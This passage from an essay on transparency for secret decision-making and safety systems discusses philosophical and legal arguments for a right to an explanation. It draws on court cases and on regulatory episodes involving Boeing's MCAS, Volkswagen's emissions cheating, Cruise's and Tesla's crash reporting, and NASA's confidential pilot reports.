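Vredenburgh calls the interest at stake "informed self-advocacy". It means being able to speak up for yourself while an institution is making its rules, plan your life around those rules, and hold the institution to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this because he never learns the charge against him or the rules of the court. Vredenburgh sees a real-life parallel in Washington, D.C., which began evaluating teachers with a complex proprietary model in 2009. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why.

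She thinks this interest is weighty in institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people set rules for others whose circumstances they know only imperfectly. An institution is non-voluntary if people cannot avoid its power or cannot reasonably do without what it distributes. Most people accept, for example, that a state may punish someone only if they had a chance to obey the law.

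The second test is harder to pass, because an opponent could say that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which an auditor could collect more easily. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, an American whom several employers rejected for low-skilled jobs after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Applicants without a lawyer in the family could have had the same evidence and not realised what it meant, because nobody had told them why the score was supposed to matter.

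Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to disclose their rules and the main reasons for them, so that people can object. She also wants people to know what generally leads to each result, so that they can plan.

A short explanation may be too vague to use, while one tailored to each person could be very expensive. Vredenburgh asks only for a high-level account of the rules, along with free experts who help people use it, as a caseworker helps someone claim benefits. She cites an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by assuming people earned their annual income evenly across the year. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so the system wrongly told them they owed money. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing exactly how the system had handled their own case.

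This right is narrower than its name suggests. It allows the technical files to be restricted, but it conflicts with the strict form of the proposal, which would withhold even the rules and the reasons. An approved auditor also cannot replace Vredenburgh's free experts, because the auditor does not work for the residents and does not have to answer their questions.

### Objections to the right

In *No right to an explanation*, two other philosophers, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, reject a general right to one. According to a summary from their research group, MINT (*Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2025), they think such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations sometimes matter.

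The grid example offers some support for this. If the operator had regularly checked its register against a national record of addresses, it would have protected the woman better than any explanation could. Vredenburgh would probably agree, since she accepts that explanations are useless without a way to appeal, and that it is sometimes better to change an institution so that people have less need to defend themselves.

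Her account of the drawbacks of explanation is incomplete for safety-critical systems because it covers the burden on institutions and the risk of gaming, but not sabotage. Residents could reasonably object to an explanation that helped someone black out their city, but the rules and reasons she wants disclosed would rarely help anyone do that.

The problem is harder when nobody can describe a system both simply and accurately. Vredenburgh acknowledges that a simplified account may give people an illusion of understanding. When the stakes are high and an institution is distributing harms, she would rule out opaque procedures that keep people from learning how to follow the rules.

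But suppose an opaque grid model would endanger two patients each winter and an intelligible one would endanger five. By Scanlon's test, the three extra patients seem to have a strong objection to the intelligible model. Vredenburgh could reply that nobody would know the opaque model was safer without examining it. This is often true of a new system, but less so of one with a long record.

### Whether the argument covers bystanders

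In CK's case, the Court of Justice confirmed that EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. That right, like the one in Article 86 of the AI Act, protects only people who were the subject of a decision. Vredenburgh's argument can also apply to other people, because it depends on whether they can escape an institution's power.

The residents of the forty districts depend on a single network for a necessity, and its operator decides who bears the burden of a shortage. The model ranked a district rather than a person, but that makes no moral difference. If the woman had known the rules, she could have objected to them or taken precautions.

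A pedestrian whom a car's braking software fails to detect has a weaker claim under this argument. The carmaker has no authority over pedestrians and sets no rules for them. Knowing how the software worked would rarely change how someone crossed the road. A warning about any known weakness would be more useful than an explanation.

Pedestrians have a better claim against the regulator that allows the car onto public roads, because they cannot avoid the effects of the regulator's decisions. The regulator could explain what standard the car met and why it considered that standard high enough. The duty to the political community that Lazar describes would require something similar. An injured pedestrian has no right to the carmaker's files under either argument, although they may need some of those files to claim compensation.

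### A gist and a security-cleared advocate

British courts sometimes hear evidence that the government considers too sensitive for a suspect to see. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, reads the secret evidence and argues for the suspect in hearings that the suspect and the suspect's own lawyers cannot attend. After reading the evidence, the special advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the suspect without permission. An advocate might read that a man visited a certain house on a certain day but be unable to ask him whether he did.

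*A v United Kingdom* (2009) concerned foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that special advocates could partly make up for secrecy, but only if the suspects knew enough about the allegations to give the advocates useful instructions. A suspect accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates could offer an alibi, while one accused only of belonging to an extremist group could do little but deny it.

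The Court found that the procedure had been unfair to four of the detainees. Two of them had seen evidence that they had raised or moved money, but not the evidence that supposedly connected the money with terrorism.

Later that year the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this rule in *AF (No 3)* to control orders, which could confine suspects to their homes for much of the day. The government could keep its sources and the details secret. But however strong the secret evidence was, it had to disclose the gist, the minimum summary a person needs to answer the case against them. Lord Hoffmann thought the European court's decision was wrong and followed it reluctantly.

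The government then revoked the orders against two of the three men rather than tell them more. The rule works because a government that refuses to disclose the gist may have to give up the restriction. The woman with the ventilator has no such leverage, since the power cut is over and she is the one bringing a claim. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that people who bring civil claims are not always entitled to a gist. Tariq was an immigration officer who claimed discrimination after losing his security clearance, so his liberty was not at stake.

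Special advocates would also need help with software. A lawyer who cannot read code would have to find an engineer with the same clearance.

### Understanding secret criteria without seeing them

EU law requires airlines to send passenger records to national units that look for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The units' computers compare the records with police databases and "pre-determined criteria". The European Commission, quoted in Verfassungsblog (2023), describes these criteria as search profiles based on past and current investigations and intelligence. They are meant to find people the police do not yet know about. A staff member has to review each match before the unit passes it on.

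In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld this system but placed strict limits on it. While the authorities are handling a case, they may keep the criteria and programs secret from the person concerned. But they must ensure that the person can understand how these work, so that they can decide whether to go to court.

If the person does go to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The person must be able to examine them too, except where there is a threat to state security, but even then the judge sees everything. The data protection officer must also have access to the criteria, and the national supervisory authority may inspect them.

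The Court did not explain how someone can understand criteria without seeing them. Suppose a system flags passengers who pay cash for a one-way ticket through a certain airport and carry no luggage. The authorities could tell a traveller that the system uses payment, route and luggage, that no single factor is enough, and that an officer reviewed the match. The traveller could then judge whether a mistake was likely, while the exact pattern stayed secret. If the authorities mentioned only a "risk assessment", the traveller would have almost no basis for judging that.

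The Court also held that the word "pre-determined" rules out machine-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had matched someone. The required human review could then become pointless, and the person might lose the right to an effective remedy.

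Read literally, this ban does not cover a model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged. But if nobody can explain that model's results, the Court's concern about remedies applies equally. The ban comes from the Court's interpretation of one directive on passenger data, so it does not apply to the grid model. The Court's reasoning still matters for any proposal to restrict explanations, because showing secret material to a judge protects people only if the judge, with expert help, can understand it.

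### An expert who works for the affected person

One evening in April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby, and found two guns and a ski mask along their routes. Some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to the company Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, calculates how much better the data fits a suspect than an unrelated person. It linked Pickett to the mask and one of the guns.

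Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code. Cybergenetics called the code a trade secret and offered an inspection on the condition that the defence expert work under video surveillance, take notes only by hand and accept an automatic penalty of $1 million for any breach. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder and the prosecution's expert, estimated that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The company later relaxed some of its conditions, but the two sides could not agree.

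In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett, Jonathan Ferrara, and William Conyers* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2020), the trial judge refused to order disclosure of the program's code. He accepted that studies had shown the program was reliable, and noted that crime laboratories use it without seeing the code.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need can have the source code of new DNA software, along with records of its testing and faults, under a protective order. Such an order limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The court said judges should consider whether there is a rational basis for granting access, how specific the request is, how they can protect the company's property, and anything unusual about the case.

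The appeal judges were not satisfied with the 36 existing studies. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had co-written six of those. None had tested whether the code correctly carried out the scientific method. People also can't check TrueAllele's result against a true value the way they can check a breathalyser reading against a blood test.

Other DNA programs had also contained errors. Outsiders who examined the code of one that New York City had developed found that it dropped some data from its calculations without notifying users, a problem that validation studies had missed. The evidence about STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, is less clear. The judges mentioned errors in its code but acknowledged that testing had revealed them first, and STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the case contained incorrect statements about its product.

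The judges thought that someone working for a person in the defendant's position should evaluate the program, with full access to the necessary tools. They thought the developer was too interested in the outcome and that the police laboratories also had an interest in the program's survival. This is a serious challenge to relying only on approved auditors, because an auditor whom the state chooses to check a system it uses could have a similar conflict of interest.

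Pickett's lawyers had proposed their own protective order. Their expert would use a separate computer, run the necessary software and copy short passages for a report. Nobody with a stake in a competing product could take part, and the parties would file everything under seal. Anyone who deliberately broke the order could face civil or criminal sanctions. The appeal judges found these terms reasonable but left the details to the trial judge. American courts often use similar orders when companies sue each other over software.

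Under such an order, the expert and the lawyers see the code, and the defendant benefits from what they find. The public may learn about an important fault if it comes up in open court, but never sees the code.

The decision covers only new DNA software that the state uses in a criminal prosecution, where a person's liberty is at stake. The judges counted eighteen courts that had refused independent examination of TrueAllele's code. The legal website FindLaw reports that a federal appeals court allowed TrueAllele evidence and left jurors to consider the hidden code when deciding how much to trust that evidence. Challenges to such software can also fail after a full hearing, as in March 2025, when the Superior Court of New Jersey (2025) refused to exclude STRmix results in another criminal case.

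This kind of access also takes considerable resources to get. Pickett had a public defender, a software specialist and the support of several national organisations, and he still had to appeal. Few people with a complaint about a power cut could do the same.

### Compensation instead of an explanation

Some injured people care more about money than about reasons. Under strict liability, they may be able to recover their losses without an explanation.

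The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, even if they were not careless. It applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which lacks the new directive's rules on disclosing evidence and presuming a defect.

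Injured people must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. This would be very hard with a secret system, so the directive helps them in several ways:

1. If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
2. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form.
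3. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for example because the technology is so complex, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions. The requirement to make evidence understandable comes close to a right to an explanation, but only for people who have already gone to court.

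Of the four arrangements, the directive is the most useful to bystanders because it covers any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product. A pedestrian injured by faulty braking software could claim compensation without showing that the software had made a decision about anyone.

However, a defendant can choose to lose the case rather than reveal its secret. Suppose a claim is worth €40,000 and disclosure would cost the company €5 million, perhaps because competitors would copy the product. Refusing to disclose would be cheaper with fewer than 125 such claims. The injured person would get the money but might never learn what went wrong, and the company could leave the fault in place.

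The directive limits this secrecy a little by requiring countries to publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts. The public will learn nothing this way from settled cases.

The time limits can also let a company avoid paying compensation if it hides a defect for long enough. A claimant has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. But the right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market or entered service, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

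### The ventilator user's four claims

The table shows what each arrangement could do for the woman with the ventilator, assuming that the law extended it to her.

| Arrangement | Knowing | Contesting | Being compensated | Preventing a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gist and special advocate | Yes, if the gist mentions her old address | Yes, through the advocate | No, unless another law provides it | She can correct her own entry |
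| Understanding the criteria, with court review | How the ranking works, but not necessarily what went wrong | Yes; the judge sees everything | No, unless another law provides it | Partly; she may think of checking the register |
| Her own expert under a protective order | Yes, if the expert can see the register | Yes | It helps her to prove a claim | Limited; the order may stop the expert from warning others |
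| Liability without fault, with presumptions | Perhaps nothing | Only by disputing liability | Yes, if she was injured and the model was defective | Only by making accidents expensive |

A gist would work well for her because the fact she needs is easy to separate from the dangerous ones. The operator could tell her that the register still had her old address without helping a saboteur. The special advocate could study the network map and check whether the cut in her district had been useful. But if the operator told her only that there had been "data inconsistencies", she would be in much the same position as the detainees who received only general allegations.

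The approach in the passenger data case would have helped her more before January, when an account of the criteria might have led her to check her entry. After the accident, the same account would give her a reason to suspect the register, and a judge could then order the operator to produce it.

An expert with the same access as Pickett's expert might find nothing, because the model worked as its builders intended and its source code contained no fault. The expert would need the register and the records of how staff updated it. Because New Jersey judges consider how specific a request is, the woman might have to ask for those records before she knew they mattered.

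Compensation is uncertain. The new directive would not apply if the operator put the model into service before 9 December 2026. If it did apply, an operator that had built the model for its own use would count as the manufacturer. The operator would argue that the software had worked correctly and that the address was wrong. The woman could reply that a safe model would have checked how old its data was, or that the feed from the register was a defective component. The directive also treats electricity as a product, but a supply that never arrived may not count as defective.

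She would also need to have suffered damage that the directive covers. If the hospital treated her in time and she recovered from the fright, she might receive nothing, because psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised. The directive leaves other claims under national law in place, so she could sue for negligence instead. An outdated register is probably better evidence of negligence than of a defective product, but she would have to find out about the register to bring that claim.

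All four arrangements depend on her taking the first step. If the operator said only that demand had exceeded supply, she might never suspect a mistake, and so might never ask for a gist, hire an expert or sue. A duty to send a short, truthful letter to everyone seriously harmed by a power cut would solve much of this problem, and the letter would contain nothing an attacker could use.

Even that letter would not reach other ventilator users who had recently moved house. They could also lose power next winter, and a gist, a sealed expert report or a private settlement would not warn them. The operator could warn them by publicly asking everyone who depends on medical equipment to check their address in the register.

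## What happened where safety explanations stayed with regulators

The grid operator is fictional, but real companies and regulators have kept safety explanations to themselves for decades. The evidence is mixed, and it comes from aircraft, diesel engines, automated cars, pilots' reports and chemical plants.

These cases are also a biased sample. Investigators study crashes and scandals closely, but a sabotage plot that failed because the plotters lacked a document usually leaves nothing to study. The record therefore probably makes secrecy look worse than it is. Boeing, Volkswagen and Cruise also misled their regulators, which no supporter of restricted explanations proposes.

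### How Boeing's MCAS software worked

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The same software played a critical part in both crashes.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines to save fuel, and had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. This made a stall more likely in some manoeuvres. (In a stall, the nose is too high for the wings to produce enough lift.) Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to counter the problem:

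1. A sensor on the fuselage measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air.
2. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.
3. If the sensor still showed a high angle after the pilots had pulled the nose up, MCAS could push it down again.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, so a fault in that sensor could set off the sequence. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

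Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before it crashed, and an extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them.

### What Boeing told the regulator and the pilots

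Boeing wanted airlines to be able to retrain their 737 pilots in a few hours on a computer or tablet. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Tatel (2023) summarised what Boeing later admitted to prosecutors. The company had assured the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed "wind-up turn", which passenger flights do not normally make. A Boeing employee then realised that MCAS also activated at ordinary speeds, and wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

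Boeing did not correct the mistake. It reminded the FAA that the agency had agreed to leave MCAS out of a report on pilot training. As a result, pilots' manuals and training materials did not mention MCAS.

The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, some employees paid by Boeing act as the FAA's representatives and approve parts of the company's designs. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the outcome catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

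JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the committee's five main findings, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over its overseers. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and its Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but Boeing had to admit the central deception.

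After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive about faulty sensors that did not name MCAS. Boeing told airlines about MCAS a few days later. In December 2018 the FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software because it assumed the directive would help pilots cope. The public learned of the estimate at a congressional hearing in December 2019, nine months after the Ethiopian crash.

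Before the first crash, Boeing withheld more than the proposal to restrict explanations would allow. Under the proposal, pilots would have been entitled to a detailed explanation because they operate the aircraft, and the FAA would have received an accurate one. Supporters can fairly say that their rule, properly enforced, would have been an improvement. Their case is weaker for the period between the crashes, when the FAA knew about the danger and had quantified it, but passengers had no chance to decide whether they accepted the risk.

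Publishing the estimate might not have prevented the second crash. Airlines had known about MCAS for four months by then, and the Ethiopian crew still could not regain control. Repairing the aircraft would have helped them more than a better explanation. Publication might still have pressured the FAA to ground the MAX sooner.

### The Flyers Rights ruling

The FAA grounded the MAX after the second crash. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, once Boeing had changed the software, hardware, manuals and proposed training. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, requested the documents behind that decision under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted details of the repairs, flight tests and safety analyses, and complained that independent experts could not judge the aircraft without them, according to *FlyersRights.org Files Boeing 737 MAX Freedom of Information Act Lawsuit Reply Brief*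 (2023). Six aviation safety experts supported the group in court.

The FAA found more than 100 relevant documents and withheld or redacted most of them. It relied on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government gets from outsiders. In June 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the decision. Flyers Rights made four arguments, and Tatel, writing for the court, rejected them all:

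- The FAA and Boeing had both promised to be transparent. The court held that such general promises did not tell Boeing that the FAA would release these particular documents.
- FAA staff had written some of the material themselves. The court accepted that their comments would reveal what Boeing had submitted.
- Boeing's methods of showing that it complied with the rules had become a kind of secret law. The court replied that the methods were specific to the MAX and bound nobody else.
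- The FAA could have released the harmless parts. The court accepted the agency's evidence that only meaningless fragments would be left. A Boeing employee had stated that even a table of contents could give competitors "a roadmap" to its methods.

The documents' value to passengers did not count, since the lower court had already held in 2021 that their importance to the public was irrelevant under Exemption 4, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 16, 2021* (2021). Under European data protection law, by contrast, the official who decided CK's request had to weigh her interest against the company's.

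Boeing said it feared that competitors would learn its design details and testing methods. Sabotage was not part of the argument, so the ruling does not show that publication would have been dangerous. The ruling also does not show that the repaired aircraft is unsafe.

The outcome closely resembles the proposal. The maker and the regulator have the full file, and everyone else has the FAA's published summary of its review. Passengers who doubt the repair have to rely on the agency that approved the original design.

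### Volkswagen's cheating diesel engines

Volkswagen wrote software to deceive the official emissions test. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and American and European laws limit them. The cars could meet the American limit, but not while running the way Volkswagen wanted in everyday driving.

Laboratories test a car's emissions by running it on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. In a notice of violation dated 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described how Volkswagen's software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the atmospheric pressure. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but the software made them less effective on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

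American rules required Volkswagen to tell the EPA about software that altered the emission controls, but the company did not. European authorities approved similar engines based on laboratory tests, much as TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's implants after seeing what PIP had prepared for it.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit organisation, exposed the problem while trying to show that diesel cars sold in America were clean on the road. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three of them with portable measuring equipment. According to their 2014 report, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly complied.

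The engineers could not tell why the results differed. California's air regulator investigated, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to correct them, but emissions stayed too high. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Defenders of restriction can point out that the engineers measured the exhaust and never saw any code. Public authorities that could refuse approval then got the explanation. This is good evidence that outsiders can sometimes check a secret system by its results. But the grid model is much harder to test from outside than a car, which anyone can buy and fit with instruments.

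Outsiders eventually read Volkswagen's software. Contag, Li and colleagues used leaked technical documents to analyse about 900 versions of engine software, and found a possible cheating device in more than 400 (*How They Did It*, 2017). By then the EU had chosen a more restricted remedy. Since 2016 it has required carmakers to explain such software to the approval authority in a file that the law keeps confidential.

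An honest file of this kind would have exposed Volkswagen without being published. But a company willing to cheat in the laboratory may also lie in the file, so the authority still has to check the file against cars on the road.

### Cruise's incomplete account

Automated cars are a more recent example. American regulators require companies to report crashes but publish only part of what they receive. The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, shows that a regulator can be misled even when it has the evidence.

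On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, tried to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, required a written account that covered what happened after the collision. NHTSA's *Consent Order* and a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, describe the account NHTSA received.

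- On the morning of 3 October, Cruise employees briefed NHTSA by video call and did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video of it, but that part failed to play.
- Later that day, Cruise gave NHTSA the full video and a written report. The report did not mention the dragging.
- On 11 October a second report left it out again.
- On 3 November Cruise finally described the dragging in an updated report.

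NHTSA said it had discovered the omission by watching the video, according to SFist (2024). California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and said it had learned about the dragging from another agency.

A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had meant to let the video "speak for itself". Fortune (2024) reported that the firm blamed a "passive, nontransparent approach" to regulators. Cruise published the findings. It paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate agreement with prosecutors, a $500,000 criminal fine. It also recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday.

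Publishing Cruise's written reports in October would have given the public the same false impression. The video corrected that impression, and a second agency acted after hearing about the video. The case therefore supports giving overseers raw records, and having more than one overseer, more than it supports publishing the company's account.

### Crash reports with the story removed

NHTSA's 2021 reporting order covers fully automated systems and driver assistance that can steer and brake at the same time but needs an attentive driver. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It gives companies five days to report a serious crash, up from one. Towing alone no longer makes a crash reportable if it involved only driver assistance.

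NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let companies develop automated cars faster and "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Five days may make little difference to a long investigation, but NHTSA hears about fewer crashes under the narrower rule for driver assistance.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA refuses to treat anything else in the report as a business secret, since similar details are widely available from the police. It asks companies to keep these requests narrow and does not promise to grant them.

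Tesla has used all three exceptions very broadly. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that the company accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, and has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Lambert thinks Tesla's customers drive more miles with these systems than anyone else's, so the number of crashes does not prove that Tesla's system is worse, though the narratives would help to determine whether it is.

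Reporters have been reconstructing some of the missing crash descriptions. The published part of each report still includes the city, month, road type, speed and time, which Lambert matches with police and news accounts of fatal crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025, in Florida and Arizona. In each, a Tesla with driver assistance engaged stopped in a live motorway lane, another vehicle hit it, and the driver died. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more.

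These matches show that the secrecy is incomplete, but they do not explain the crashes. NHTSA counts a system as engaged if it was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the driver may have switched it off before the crash. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell from the reports why the two cars stopped. Drivers who use the same software would want to know, and it is hard to see how a saboteur could use the answer.

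Popa reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's supervised driving system in April 2026 and, at Tesla's request, kept its own safety review secret. Other European countries were due to vote on wider approval, while their citizens could not read the reasoning behind the Dutch approval.

### What the robotaxi narratives revealed

Tesla also withheld the crash narratives for its robotaxis until May 2026, arguing that competitors could use them to judge its progress. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes the release of all 17 narratives, which covered July 2025 to March 2026.

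Many of the narratives were favourable to Tesla. In six of the crashes, the robotaxi was standing still when somebody else ran into it. In five, the robotaxi was driving itself when it hit or scraped a stationary object, such as a metal chain, a kerb or a parked tow truck. In the two most surprising crashes, a remote human operator took over a stuck car and drove it into a metal fence in one case and a construction barrier in the other.

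Outsiders could hardly see that hazard while the narratives were secret, because the reports listed these crashes as happening with the automated system engaged. A third crash of the same kind followed in Houston in May. Tesla's report on it had a readable narrative, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), so outsiders could recognise the pattern.

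Published narratives also make independent research possible. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, who work for an institute funded by American insurers, read narratives of crashes involving driverless cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This let them compare the cars with human drivers, who often don't report minor bumps. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

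The researchers could not have made this comparison from crash counts alone, because only 22% of the crashes of highly automated vehicles were definitely or possibly serious enough to report. In this case, publication helped a company with a good record. The researchers also warn that reading every narrative by hand will become impractical as the number of cars grows.

Some of the secrecy continues. In March 2026 Tesla asked NHTSA to keep information about eight crashes confidential under Exemption 4, which also covered Boeing's documents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). NHTSA plans to keep publishing the reports every month, with personal details and claimed business secrets removed, according to *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. The federal government is also developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave, Claims Journal reported in July (*US Takes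 Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. It also points out that a company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it, so the regulator may have no information to withhold or publish. Ford, which had not designed its data systems to report crashes, learned of one fatal crash from social media after two weeks, and of another from federal investigators after a month.

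### Pilots' confidential reports

The strongest evidence for secrecy comes from a system that protects people who admit mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

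The FAA set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over them, took over the collection of reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of something unsafe.
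2. NASA's analysts read it and may call the person for more details.
3. They remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the person's name on it, stamped with the date as proof of filing.
4. The FAA may not use the report to punish the person. If it learns about a violation in another way, it will normally still make a finding but waive any fine or suspension, provided the person filed within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and had no violation on record from the previous five years.

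The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports, recently around 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

NASA's reporting system makes much of its information public. Anyone can search a database of anonymized reports, and NASA issues a monthly bulletin and sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others. In November 2018, soon after the Lion Air crash, a 737 MAX captain filed a report calling the aircraft's flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Journalists found the report in the public database after the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

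The number of reports strongly suggests that protection encourages people to report problems, but nobody has run the system without protection for comparison. The promise to waive penalties may also matter more than the secrecy. Because reporting is voluntary, the database cannot show how often a problem occurs.

NASA hides who was involved and publishes what happened, while Tesla's driver-assistance reports identify the company, the place and the time but leave out what happened. Supporters of restricted explanations can cite NASA's system as evidence that people need confidentiality before they will admit errors, but not as evidence that the public should not read about those errors.

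Aviation also has a more private arrangement, in which airlines voluntarily share flight data and staff reports with the FAA. The law stops the agency from releasing them if doing so would discourage airlines from sharing, and the public mostly sees summaries. Commercial flying in America is very safe, which is consistent with this private exchange working, although better aircraft, training and air traffic control have surely contributed too.

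Clerks at the grid operator could use a scheme like NASA's to report that the medical register was months out of date. They might be more willing to report this if their managers could not identify them. The operator could publish the problem without naming anyone.

### Chemical accident scenarios in reading rooms

The United States has also tried a compromise between publication and secrecy. Under a 1990 law, plants with large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must give the EPA estimates of how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach in a serious accident, and how many people live within that distance. Around 15,000 plants had to file their first plans by June 1999.

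The EPA had intended to put everything on the internet. The FBI and others warned that a searchable national database would help terrorists to find the plants where an attack would threaten the most people. In August 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which stopped the release of the scenarios while the government compared the risks and benefits. The rules that followed in 2000 let people read the scenarios under supervision:

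- The government provides at least 50 reading rooms across the country.
- Readers must show photo identification and sign in. They can take notes but cannot copy the documents or take them away.
- Each reader may see the scenarios for ten plants a month anywhere in the country, as well as those for any plant that could affect the area where they live or work.
- Officials who release the scenarios improperly can be prosecuted, but a plant may publish its own.

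Much of the rest of each plan, such as the plant's accident history, remained available to the public.

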